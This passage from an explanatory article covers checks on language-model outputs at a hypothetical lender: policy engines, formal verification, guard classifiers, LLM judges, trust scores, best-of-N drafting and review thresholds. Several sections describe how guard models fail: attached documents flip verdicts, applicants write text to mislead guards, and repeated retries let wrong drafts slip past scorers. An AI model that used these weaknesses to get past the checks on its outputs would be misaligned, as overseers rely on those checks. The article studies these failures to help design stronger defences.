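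Tight rules also block useful work. When the engine refused actions without explanation, the models completed 68.9% of customer service tasks instead of 72.7%. In a separate test with attackers, the engine allowed the models only to read records. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the models also completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%, because many of those tasks required making changes.

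An engine enforces whatever rules it has, including bad ones. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied rules that determine who may use which cloud resources. Administrators often struggle to confirm that these rules permit exactly what they intend. On the hardest task in a user study, participants judged changes to the rules correctly 39% of the time. A tool that described in plain language what the rules allowed raised this to 93%. Even if a language model writes the rules, someone still has to check them.

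### Testing an answer against a written policy

Much of a lender's policy is in prose manuals that schemas and tool permissions don't cover. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate such a manual into logic and test a model's answer against it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* includes the rule that a loan above 500,000 requires a co-signer. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a loan of 600,000 doesn't need one. Language models translate this answer into a premise, that the amount is 600,000, and a claim, that no co-signer is required. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then finds that the claim contradicts the rule.

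If M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, the main results are:

- Valid: C follows from M and P.
- Invalid: the opposite of C follows from M and P.
- Satisfiable: neither follows, so the answer depends on something it leaves out.

The solver's step is exact, but language models can introduce errors when they translate the policy document into rules and when they translate each answer into premises and claims. To reduce errors in translating the answer, several models translate it separately, and by default the check gives a firm verdict only where they all agree. They may still all misread it the same way, for instance by treating income before tax as income after tax.

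Translation can also leave something out. A valid result covers only the statements that the policy has variables for. In an AWS example, a student claims an extension with a fake doctor's note, and the check may accept the claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine. A lending policy with the same gap would accept a forged employer's letter. This seems to be a general difficulty with turning law into logic, since *NeuroSTAR* (2026) found that missing vocabulary was the main limitation. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) adds that the reliability of such translations depends critically on how the model is prompted.

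AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) promotes a system that checks AI answers. Amazon's paper on the system, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* by An, Bayless and colleagues, reported 99.4% "soundness" over 1,689 decisions. It defines soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, so a check that never approved anything would score 100%. The system approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly, or about one in 18. It approved only 14.9% of the valid answers.

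The imaginary lender has 9,800 files a month that are sound, and a recognition rate of 14.9% would leave about 8,300 of them unapproved. An and colleagues intend the system to be cautious, and expect firms either to have a model revise the unapproved answers or to pass them to staff. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the system judged valid from 9% to 46%. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average. The system reports its findings but does not block anything, so the lender would have to write the code that acts on them.

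Checking the translated policy by hand improves the results. For an airline's refund rules, several hours of expert work reduced wrongful approvals from two to none in 62 tests and raised the share of valid answers recognised from 25% to 45.5%. Some of that work exposed gaps in the original document. For example, it offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but did not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one. Translation could not resolve this because the airline had not decided it in writing.

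### A letter limited to 12 reason codes

Exact rules can limit the reasons given in the lender's refusal letters to approved wording. Suppose the lender approves 12 reason codes, each with a fixed sentence, such as "Your debt payments are too high for your income." The model may return only one to four of these codes. A mask blocks any other output, a few lines of code reject duplicates, and a template inserts the approved sentence for each code.

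There are now 12 + 132 + 1,320 + 11,880 = 13,344 possible letters, counting different orders separately, all built from 12 sentences that a lawyer can read in a few minutes. No letter can contain an insult, an invented law or a promise to reconsider. This guarantee would not cover a friendly paragraph that the model added in its own words.

Assume, again for illustration, that the lender refuses 3,000 applicants a month and the model picks the wrong main reason for 2% of them. All 3,000 letters, including the 60 wrong ones, pass the format check because it doesn't test whether the reason is correct. The list can also cause errors, because a model restricted to 12 codes must choose one when none fits. AWS advises adding a value such as "other" or "none" to closed lists for this reason, and the lender could send those cases to a person.

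The lender can also attach a condition to each code. The code for high debt payments might be available only when payments exceed 40% of income. Suppose the applicant with the $900 transfer is refused because she has missed several payments. Her debt payments are 41% of her income, but the case file overstates her income and lists them as 30%, so the condition blocks the code even though it applies to her. With the correct income, the code would be available, but the condition could not show whether debt or missed payments counted more heavily against her. That depends on how many points the scorecard deducted for each, so the lender should take the reason from the scorecard rather than let the language model choose it.

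## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Firms use trained classifiers, called guard models, to check whether an input or output breaks a written policy when the answer depends on what the text means. For example, exact rules can't determine whether a chatbot's reply amounts to investment advice, or whether a loan officer's request falls outside the document reader's approved purpose. Guard models can be used for these cases, but unlike format checks, they will sometimes be wrong.

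### From a policy to a verdict

Most guard models are themselves language models, usually smaller than the model they check. A typical guard computes one score for "safe" and another for "unsafe". If these scores are s and u, the probability that the text breaks the policy is

> exp(u) / (exp(s) + exp(u)).

Scores of 1 for "safe" and 3 for "unsafe" give an 88% probability that the text is unsafe. The firm chooses the threshold for blocking, so a guard set to 50% would stop this text and one set to 90% would let it through. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system that lets a firm change the threshold and the list of banned categories with every request, so a lender's chatbot and its document reader could have different settings. Some commercial guards return only a verdict. Even when a guard gives a number, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) find no clear evidence in *POLY-GUARD* that it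 is an accurate probability.

Older classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, screen for fixed categories of risk, including violence and self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier learns from labeled examples rather than from the policy itself. People apply the policy to thousands of examples, and the classifier infers the policy's boundary from their labels. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but the firm has to retrain it whenever the policy changes.

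Fixed categories also omit much of what a regulated firm worries about. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which became legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. Llama Guard has no category for unauthorised refunds.

Newer guards take the firm's own policy as an input, along with the text to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, returns a verdict and its reasoning. In principle, a lender could change a sentence in its policy and the guard would apply the new version to the next request. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

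Hoover and colleagues, who include researchers at the bank Capital One, trained a guard of this kind called DynaGuard. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They then combined these rules into 40,000 policies and paired the policies with simulated conversations. A language model labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, because models judge single rules best. DynaGuard then had to learn to apply the whole policy at once.

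On a separate test of 543 conversations, the largest DynaGuard model had an F1 score of 73.1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a guard catches most violations and most of its flags are correct. Llama Guard 3, which accepts custom categories, scored 13.1.

### Whether the guard follows the policy

A guard model can give the right verdict without using the policy if the text resembles something it learned to block in training. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting from each policy only the rules that a conversation had broken, which made "safe" the right verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned step by step first. The largest DynaGuard model, trained for custom policies, switched in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should not affect the verdict, also reduced that model's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

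*SingGuard* (2026) describes a training method that prevents a guard from succeeding by memorising category names. The same content appears under several policies, and the correct label changes with the policy.

A classifier can also misapply a rule after a small edit. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) cut a data-retention limit from 90 days to 30. One of their guard's two outputs still classed all six newly forbidden actions as compliant. The other flagged all six, but also flagged six actions that kept data for only 14 days, which the rule allowed. Numerical limits like this belong in ordinary code. For rules that code can't express, a lender should rerun test cases on both sides of the boundary after every edit.

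### A general language model as judge

A firm can also give its policy to a general-purpose model instead of a specialised guard, an approach called LLM-as-judge. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading general models and five policy-reading guards on 1,000 conversations. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model had to name exactly the rules the conversation broke, about six on average.

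| Type of policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| The same structure in invented terms | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

This scoring is strict, because one missed or extra rule makes the whole answer wrong. A lender that only needs to know whether to stop a letter would see better results. The answer key came from a majority vote of other language models, and experts agreed with just over 90% of the sample they reviewed, so some answers marked wrong may be right. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.5.

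Models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. When a rule had exceptions, they often applied one on the basis of a single relevant phrase, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Lending policies contain many exceptions, so a lender using a smaller guard should probably have it check one rule per request. With a 29-rule policy and 10,000 case files a month, that means 290,000 requests instead of 10,000.

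### Cost, delay and consistency

| | Fixed-category classifier | Policy-reading guard | General model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Thousands of labelled examples for each policy, then cheap to run | No new labels for a new policy, but more computing per verdict | No training, but running costs differ widely between models of similar accuracy |
| Delay | Low | 0.2 to 1.3 seconds for DynaGuard | For a small model, 0.2 seconds without written reasoning and 8.4 with it |
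| Consistency | Added documents can change the verdict | The order of the rules can change the verdict | The order of the rules can change the verdict, less often with reasoning |

When a guard model reasons before giving its verdict, most of the delay comes from writing out the reasoning. Li and colleagues trained a guard to replace most of that text with ten internal steps, which reduced the average delay to 0.75 seconds. Hu and colleagues trained a small guard model to choose a label directly, which took 58 milliseconds. A version of the same model that generated its answer as text took 514 milliseconds, with no clear difference in accuracy.

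The time saved matters for a chatbot, or for an agent that needs approval before every action, but much less for the lender's document reader. Even at 8.4 seconds per file, one processor could screen 10,000 case files a month in about 23 hours, although long files would take longer.

When Hu and colleagues used their guard to control an agent's actions, reviews took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds when a general model acted as judge. The agent completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with the guard and 57 with the judge, a difference that could be due to chance. All attacks failed with both, but they also failed with no guard at all, so the experiment can't show which protects better.

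OpenAI combines the methods in some areas. A small classifier flags content that might be a problem, and a slower reasoning model then checks only that content against the policy. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing in some of OpenAI's recent launches. The small classifier has to flag nearly all problem content, because the reasoning model doesn't check the rest.

Switching from one kind of guard to another can change which outputs a firm blocks. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) scored 4,276 outputs with a fast set of small classifiers and again with a language model as judge. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.456, so each accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The two methods may detect different problems, in which case using both would help, but a correlation can't show which is right when they disagree.

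OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that a judge model's written reasoning can include invented content and may not reflect the policy the firm supplied. A lender that must keep records should keep the reasoning as a clue to what went wrong, not as proof that the judge model applied the policy.

### How guards do on financial rules

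Kang and colleagues built Poly-Guard to test guards on sector-specific rules. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight areas, including finance, human resources and law. The finance rules draw on bodies such as the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Language models with few safety restrictions wrote examples that broke each rule, then rewrote them as acceptable text on the same topic.

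The main measure is F1, which combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of violations that the guard catches:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

These are some of the finance results for the 19 guards tested.

| Guard | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 86.5 | 77.1 |
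| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 64.6 | 82.8 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 64.1 | 53.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A firm that chose a well-known guard without testing it could therefore get almost no protection in this area. A newer version isn't always better. On rules from the EU AI Act, Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8 and Llama Guard 4 only 5.3.

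Guards with similar F1 scores can also differ widely in how often their flags are correct. Llama Guard 2 and Bedrock Guardrail have almost the same F1, but their recall figures imply that about 53% of Llama Guard 2's flags were correct, compared with 81% of Bedrock's. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67, higher than either.

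The benchmark in *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers financial regulation in more depth and includes newer models. The researchers used a language model to extract prohibited conduct from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and experts then labelled 1,020 pairs of questions and responses. The researchers also trained their own guard, also called FinGuard, on generated examples that included compliant near-copies of forbidden questions, such as "How to identify fabricated financial statements" in place of "How to fabricate financial statements".

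FinGuard had an F1 of 85.4 on responses. The best general-purpose guard, Qwen3Guard, scored 73.5 on its strict setting but 19.4 on its loose one. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, scored 64.1, and Llama Guard 3 scored 28.9. Flagging every response would have given an F1 of 47.

FinGuard scored 90.2 on questions, only about six points higher than flagging every question, which would have scored 84 because 73% of them broke a rule. The general models all scored below 84, including GPT-5.1 at 74.3.

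Dou and colleagues also adapted FinGuard to ten unfamiliar policy documents without any human-labelled training examples, which raised its F1 score from 68.4 to 93.6. All 100 test questions were violations, so FinGuard must have caught 88 of them after the adaptation, up from 52. The test couldn't measure false blocks, which matters because a guard can always catch more violations by flagging more questions.

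Training on a sector's rules seems to help a great deal, but a good result under one law may not carry over to another. Hu and colleagues' guard judged 90% of cases correctly under the EU's data protection law and 39% under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, although the HIPAA test had only 107 cases. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that public tests of financial compliance are sparse, and that a model that scores well may still break an institution's own policies.

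A more basic problem for the lender is that Poly-Guard and FinGuard scores don't show how well a guard would find errors in case files. Poly-Guard's finance section covers fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering, and FinGuard's categories are similar. Neither covers mistakes such as counting a brother's $900 transfer as income. The scores are still relevant to the lender's chatbot.

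### When documents change the verdict

Guards often receive more than the text they are judging. If the main model works from retrieved documents, the guard may receive them too. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether harmless documents affect the verdict. They had five guards judge 6,795 harmful requests, each with and without five related Wikipedia passages. The guards also judged about 54,000 responses from eight models, with and without the passages.

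The researchers measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which a guard's verdict changed. It averaged 10.9% for verdicts on requests, ranging from 3% to 24% across guards, and 8.4% for verdicts on responses. Of the flips on requests, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The researchers checked 150 of the flips on responses by hand and found that 64% of those also went from correct to wrong.

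A single passage was enough to cause many of these flips, and adding more made little difference. On 1,569 safe requests that looked risky, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but two-thirds of those changes corrected a mistake. Ordinary informational text seems to push input guards towards "safe", which reduces false blocks and increases misses.

Simple fixes did not solve the problem. More reasoning reduced one guard's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the flips on requests were then for the worse.

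The lender's guard might receive a draft letter alongside thirty pages of bank statements. She et al. studied harmful requests and Wikipedia passages, and their rates may not apply here, so the lender should test the guard with real documents attached. The guard should receive only the draft for checks that don't need the documents, such as a check for insulting language.

Some applicants may also write text to mislead the guard. Kang and colleagues found that most guards they tested remained vulnerable to such attacks. Dou and colleagues did not test FinGuard against general attacks. A guard's verdict should therefore not be the only check before a payment or other hard-to-reverse action.

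### What 670 flags mean

Suppose the lender finds a guard that works on case files, catching 90% of bad files and wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its flags would be correct and its F1 would be 92.

Among the lender's actual files, 98% are sound. Each month, the guard flags 180 of the 200 bad files, but it also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 27% of the 670 flags staff receive are correct. F1 falls to 41, even though the guard has not changed, because sound files now outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1.

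If b is the share of files that are bad, r the share of those that the guard catches, and f the share of sound files that it wrongly flags, then

> precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

When bad files are rare, precision depends most on the false positive rate, f. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 27% to 29%, while cutting f from 5% to 1% would increase it from 27% to 65%. However, a guard can achieve a low f by flagging very little. Verma and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 2.2% for a guard that checked agents' actions in advance, but it reduced unsafe actions only from 10.6% to 7.7%.

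A guard with 27% precision can still be useful. At six minutes per file, as assumed earlier, checking the 670 flagged files takes 67 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all 10,000. About one in 470 of the files that the guard passes is bad, compared with one in 50 before screening. But if the lender blocks every flagged file automatically, it will stop 490 sound applications a month. If it sends them to staff instead, they may start to dismiss the flags, because nearly three out of four will be false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

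These figures also depend on the assumed 2% error rate. The lender can estimate precision by checking flagged files, but finding the 20 misses among 9,330 passed files is much harder and requires careful sampling.

### Who gets wrongly stopped

The 490 false flags may not be spread evenly across applicants. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,800 sound files include letters in a language or dialect that was rare in the guard's training data, and that the guard wrongly flags 15% of them. That makes 150 false flags, and the other 340 fall on the remaining 8,800 files, a rate of 3.9%. The overall rate is still 5%, but applicants with those letters have to wait for a manual check almost four times as often as the others.

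Direct measurements of this problem in lending are hard to find. The closest evidence on languages comes from OpenAI, which gave its guards the same exam questions in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger guard answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The exam tested general knowledge, not the ability to apply a policy, so the scores don't measure the rate of false blocks. Still, a guard that understands a letter less well is likely to make more mistakes about it, which could include misses as well as false blocks.

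The evidence on dialect is more indirect. In the earlier dental hygienist example, the model that rejected only the ungrammatical loan request was making the lending decision rather than screening text, but a guard built from a similar model could respond to the same features of the writing.

The lender can test for this by taking 200 files that the guard should pass, having fluent speakers rewrite the applicants' letters in another dialect or language without changing the facts, and comparing the number of false flags. At the rates above, it would expect about 8 for the original letters and 30 for the rewritten ones, a difference too large to be explained by chance. It could also remove the applicant's own writing from the guard's input wherever the check doesn't need it.

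## Scoring models that accept, reject or rank generated outputs

A guard model judges whether text breaks a written policy, but a lender also wants to know how likely each case file is to be right. An output scorer, a trained model that gives each generated output a number, can estimate this. The generative model drafts a case file, the scorer rates it, and ordinary code compares the score with a threshold. The code can then accept the file, reject it, choose it over other drafts, or pass it to a member of staff.

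Scoring models work best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. To find an applicant's income, the generative model must search thirty pages of bank statements, while the scorer only compares one figure with the lines it came from. But deciding whether a brother's $900 transfer counts as income is as hard for the scorer as for the generator, and both may make the same mistake. A scorer's value therefore depends on its training data and how much it has in common with the generator.

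| Form | What the score comes from | What it shares with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness score | Training on pairs of passages and statements, labelled as supported or unsupported | The source documents, and sometimes the same underlying model |
| Reliability score, such as FICO's | The generator's training data and answers that experts approved | That data, and often the same experts |
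| Ranking of several drafts | Several separate checks, with weights that people choose | The source documents |
| Abstention below a threshold | Any of these scores, with a cut-off based on outputs that staff have checked | The cut-off fits only the generator that produced those outputs |

### Support in the documents

A groundedness scorer estimates the probability that some source passages support a statement. Developers usually train it on many pairs of statements and passages labelled by people or other models. To score a whole summary, software splits it into claims, scores each claim against the most relevant passages and combines the results.

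For facts that affect the decision, the lender should score a summary by its lowest-scoring claim rather than by the average. If nine claims score 0.99 and a tenth, about an invented employer's letter, scores 0.10, the average is still 0.90. Using the lowest score will wrongly block more long summaries, because a summary with more claims is more likely to contain one that scores low even when every claim is sound.

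A scorer trained separately from the generator is still only partly independent of it. Both models read the same documents, so the scorer would treat a false income as fully supported if it matched a forged payslip. If the models come from the same family, they may also misread a table in the same way. A high score also doesn't show how the generator reached its answer. FICO's *Worried about Gen AI Hallucinations?* points out that a response can refer to a retrieved document that the model did not use.

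### FICO's Trust Score

FICO, the company behind the credit score that most large US lenders use, sells its own small language models for banks. Each answer comes with a Trust Score from 1 to 999. A separate model, which FICO calls a "sidecar", calculates the score from how much training data was relevant to the answer and how closely the answer matches ones that experts have approved.

Coverage is the amount of relevant training data. FICO argues that a model with few examples of a topic draws inferences from noise, and that most models do not check whether they have enough data to answer. In American Banker's *Seeking better results, FICO launches bank-specific AI models*, Scott Zoldi, FICO's chief analytics officer, describes a model trained on only three examples of a financial instrument in Kazakhstan. The model will still produce an answer, he says, but its Trust Score should be low.

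The approved answers are called knowledge anchors. Each pairs a question the model is supposed to answer with an acceptable response. Experts at the bank write them. Zoldi told American Banker that there might be 100 or 200, while FICO says there could be a thousand or more, depending on how much the model has to cover.

In FICO's example, a call-centre agent asks the language model what to offer a customer who is struggling to repay a debt. The trust model removes words that don't belong to the subject and converts the question into a latent representation, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then measures how close the question is to the knowledge anchors, and does much the same with the answer. A close match raises the score. The bank chooses the threshold below which it won't rely on an answer.

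An answer can be close in meaning to the approved answer and still be wrong. If the approved answer offers a three-month payment holiday, an answer offering six months could be very close to it. FICO says its representation can measure subtle differences between answers, but gives no error rate for cases like this.

Zoldi described the scorer to VentureBeat, a technology news site, as "an independent generative AI algorithm", and said it draws on the data that FICO used to build the language model. The scorer and the model are therefore separate software, but they can share errors. For example, if the bank's experts misunderstand a new rule on hardship, the mistake can enter both the training examples and the anchors, and a wrong answer will then score well. The shared data is also useful, because measuring coverage requires access to it. A lender that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic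 cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot calculate this part of the score.

FICO's launch announcement (2025) gives the company's own performance figures: "38% lifts" in uses that check compliance and lifts of more than 35% in analysing transactions, for example to detect fraud. These figures describe the language and transaction models, not the Trust Score, and the announcement gives no baseline. Zoldi told American Banker that in trials the models did as well as some of the best human underwriters. None of this shows how often a wrong answer gets a high Trust Score. A bank could find out by taking a few hundred questions with known answers, making half of the answers wrong, and comparing the scores of the right and wrong answers. It should also compare the small model with a larger one, because Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester Research, told American Banker that such models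 are likely to lag the leading ones on newer capabilities such as reasoning.

At the imaginary lender, knowledge anchors would suit the chatbot better than the document reader. Experts can write an approved answer to "Which documents prove self-employed income?" because it is the same for every applicant, but they can't write one in advance for a particular applicant's income. "Her monthly income is $3,300" and "Her monthly income is $2,400" would probably lie close to the same anchors, so the score would do little to distinguish the right figure from the wrong one.

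### Choosing the best of several drafts

A generative model can write a different draft each time, so a firm can request several and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes such a system at eBay. When a cardholder asks their bank to reverse a payment, the seller's side can contest the request with a short written case and evidence such as tracking records or a photograph of the delivery. The written case must follow the card network's rules, avoid prohibited terms and leave out personal data.

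eBay previously ran separate services for personal data and harmful content after a single draft, and staff dealt with the failures. The newer system first extracts the text from any images and masks personal data. It then generates several drafts at once and checks each for personal data, harmful content, format and rules specific to disputes. Check j gives draft y a mark g_j(y) between 0 and 1 and has a weight w_j. The compliance score is the weighted average:

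> C(y) = Σ w_j g_j(y) / Σ w_j.

If the best draft reaches the threshold, the system stops and returns it. Otherwise it generates more drafts until it runs out of time. Agaram Sundar and Morabia report that a typical run makes 5 attempts within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance. People set the weights, and learning better ones from data is future work.

An average can hide a serious failure. A draft that passes ten of eleven equally weighted checks and scores zero on the other still averages 91%, even if the failed check is the one for account numbers. A lender should reject any draft that fails such a critical check and use the weighted average only to rank the rest.

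The system's drafts were associated with more successful disputes:

| Disputes | Won with the system | Won in the control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.7% of 659 | 34.6% of 1,548 | 11.0 points |
| Payment fraud | 50.5% of 501 | 48.7% of 708 | 1.8 points |
| Item not received | 30.3% of 152 | 22.7% of 840 | 7.5 points |

eBay did not assign disputes to the groups at random, and Agaram Sundar and Morabia warn that the mix of cases may differ. It does, and by enough to explain most of the overall gain. Fraud disputes are easier to win, and they made up 76% of the system's group but only 46% of the control group. With the system's mix of cases, the control group would have won about 43% instead of 34.6%, so roughly eight of the eleven points come from the mix. Within each type of dispute, the difference for fraud could easily be chance, and the confidence interval for items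 not received runs from 0.2 to 15.7 points. The paper also doesn't compare five drafts with one, so it can't show whether selecting among drafts contributed anything.

Compliance also differs from quality. In a separate set of 770 reviews of generated evidence, the estimated average rating was 3.17 out of 5. Only about a tenth of the reviews contained a formal flag, such as an inaccurate title, while about three-quarters contained written comments. Counting only the flags would miss most of what the reviewers noticed.

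The paper is inconsistent about what happens when no draft is good enough. Its diagram shows drafts below the threshold going to a person, but its pseudocode returns the highest-scoring draft when time runs out, whatever the score. A lender that copied the pseudocode would send out drafts below the threshold without human review, in the cases that most needed it.

Agaram Sundar and Morabia estimate running costs by adding the cost of generating drafts to the cost of manual handling. This leaves out the cost of a bad output that gets through. Drafts are cheap, so by this measure another attempt almost always looks better than referring the case to staff.

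### How retrying weakens a scorer

Each new draft gives the scorer another chance to make a mistake. Consider an application for which every draft will be wrong, perhaps because the payslip is unreadable, and a scorer that passes 5% of wrong drafts. The chance that it rejects eight in a row is 0.95⁸, or 66%, if its errors on different drafts are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one is therefore

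> 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

A scorer with a miss rate of 5% on one draft thus has a miss rate of 34% on the application.

Retrying does help when the scorer wrongly rejects a correct draft. To compare this benefit with the added risk of passing a wrong draft, suppose the lender's model gets every draft right for 9,800 applications and every draft wrong for the other 200. The scorer passes 95% of correct drafts and 5% of wrong ones, and the lender generates a new draft after each rejection.

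| Attempt | Sound files newly accepted | Bad files newly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,310 | 10 |
| 2 | 466 | 10 |
| 3 | 23 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 30 |

The second attempt is probably worthwhile because it saves staff from reviewing 466 sound files while accepting only about ten bad ones. By the fourth attempt, nearly every file still in the queue is bad, and the lender accepts nine bad files for each sound one. After eight attempts, the lender has accepted about 67 of the 200 bad files, and staff have reviewed only the other 133.

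These figures assume that errors are independent. If every draft contains the same mistake and the scorer always scores it the same way, eight attempts are no worse than one. Real drafts probably fall between these two cases. The model may also get some applications right on a second try, which would make an early retry more useful than the table suggests.

Best-of-N selection has the same weakness, even if the firm generates all the drafts at once. If all eight drafts are wrong, the highest-scoring one is the one whose error the scorer is worst at detecting. A lender can compensate with a stricter threshold for each draft. But to keep the chance of passing a wrong draft at 5% over eight attempts, when every draft is wrong, the scorer may pass only 0.64% of wrong drafts, and a threshold that strict would also reject many sound ones. A simpler rule is to allow one retry and, if that fails,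 refer the file to a person along with the rejected drafts. The lender should also log the number of attempts, because a file that passed on the third try is much more likely to be wrong than one that passed on the first.

### When a file should go to a person

Cost determines which files are worth a person's time. Let p be the probability that a file is bad, c the cost of a review, r the share of bad files that reviewers catch, and L the cost of a miss. Without a review, the expected cost is pL. With one, the lender pays c and still misses a share 1 − r of the bad files, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. Review is cheaper when

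> c + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to p > c / (rL).

If a review costs $10, reviewers catch 80% of errors and a missed error costs $200, a file is worth reviewing when its risk of error is above 10 / (0.8 × 200) = 6.25%. Only 2% of the lender's files contain an error. With these figures, reviewing every file would cost $100,000 a month and prevent $32,000 of losses, so the lender needs a scorer to find the files with a risk above 6.25%.

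The result is only as reliable as the estimates of L and r. The $200 might cover the lender's own losses but not the harm to an applicant it wrongly refuses. If the lender includes that harm and sets the cost of a miss at $2,000, the threshold falls to 0.625%, below the average risk of a file. The lender could also use different values for different outcomes, such as a higher one for refusals than for small changes in the interest rate.

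If hurried reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the threshold for review rises from 6.25% to 25%, so the lender should review fewer files under the formula. That is correct as long as the reviews stay bad, but improving them may be worth far more than cutting their number. The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce into sound files. Where the law requires a person to review a decision, the lender must provide that review regardless of the formula's result.

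### Turning scores into probabilities

The review rule requires a probability, but most scorers don't supply one that a firm can use directly. FICO describes its Trust Score as a "risk-ranking", so an answer scored 900 should be safer than one scored 600, but the scores don't show how often answers at either level are wrong. A scorer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual outcomes, so that about 5% of the files it assigns a 5% risk turn out to be bad.

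To calibrate a score, the lender has staff check a sample of files and calculates the share of bad ones at each level. The results might look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

| Score | Files a month | Bad files | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 to 999 | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 700 to 899 | 2,000 | 36 | 1.8% |
| 500 to 699 | 700 | 56 | 8.0% |
| Below 500 | 300 | 94 | 31.3% |

With a threshold of 6.25%, the lender would review the 1,000 files that score below 700. This costs $10,000, catches 120 of the 150 bad files among them and prevents $24,000 of losses. Another 50 bad files score 700 or more and go unreviewed, so 80 of the original 200 remain. If each miss cost $2,000, the lender would also review the files that score 700 to 899.

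Estimating these rates requires checking many files. A random sample of 500 would include about 350 files from the top band, and in half of such samples none of those 350 would be bad. Only about 35 files would score 500 to 699, and two or three of them would be bad, which is too few to tell whether the rate in that band is above 6.25%. The lender should therefore check extra files from the bands near its threshold. Even 300 files from the 500 to 699 band would leave some doubt about whether its rate is above the threshold.

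To be useful, a calibrated scorer must also spread files across a range of risk scores, as the one in the table does. A scorer that assigned a 2% risk to every file would be perfectly calibrated at this lender, but it could not separate good files from bad ones, and no file would reach the review threshold.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods choose a threshold that limits an error rate, and they work with any score, calibrated or not. Suppose a lender wants to accept at most 10% of bad files. It scores 99 bad files, sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, and then accepts only new files that score above it.

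If the next bad file comes from the same process as those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It scores above the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of accepting it is at most 10%. In general, with n bad files and a limit of α, the threshold is the k-th highest score, where

> k = α(n + 1), rounded down.

A limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 bad files, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999. If 2% of files are bad, finding 99 by random sampling means checking about 4,950 files. At the six minutes per file assumed earlier, that takes about 495 hours.

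The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new file and the earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. An update to the generative model, a new payslip format, or applicants learning what kind of letter scores well can break this assumption. So can the way the lender collects the bad files. If its reviewers tend to overlook errors like the $900 transfer, the 99 files will contain few such errors, and the 10% limit will not apply to them.

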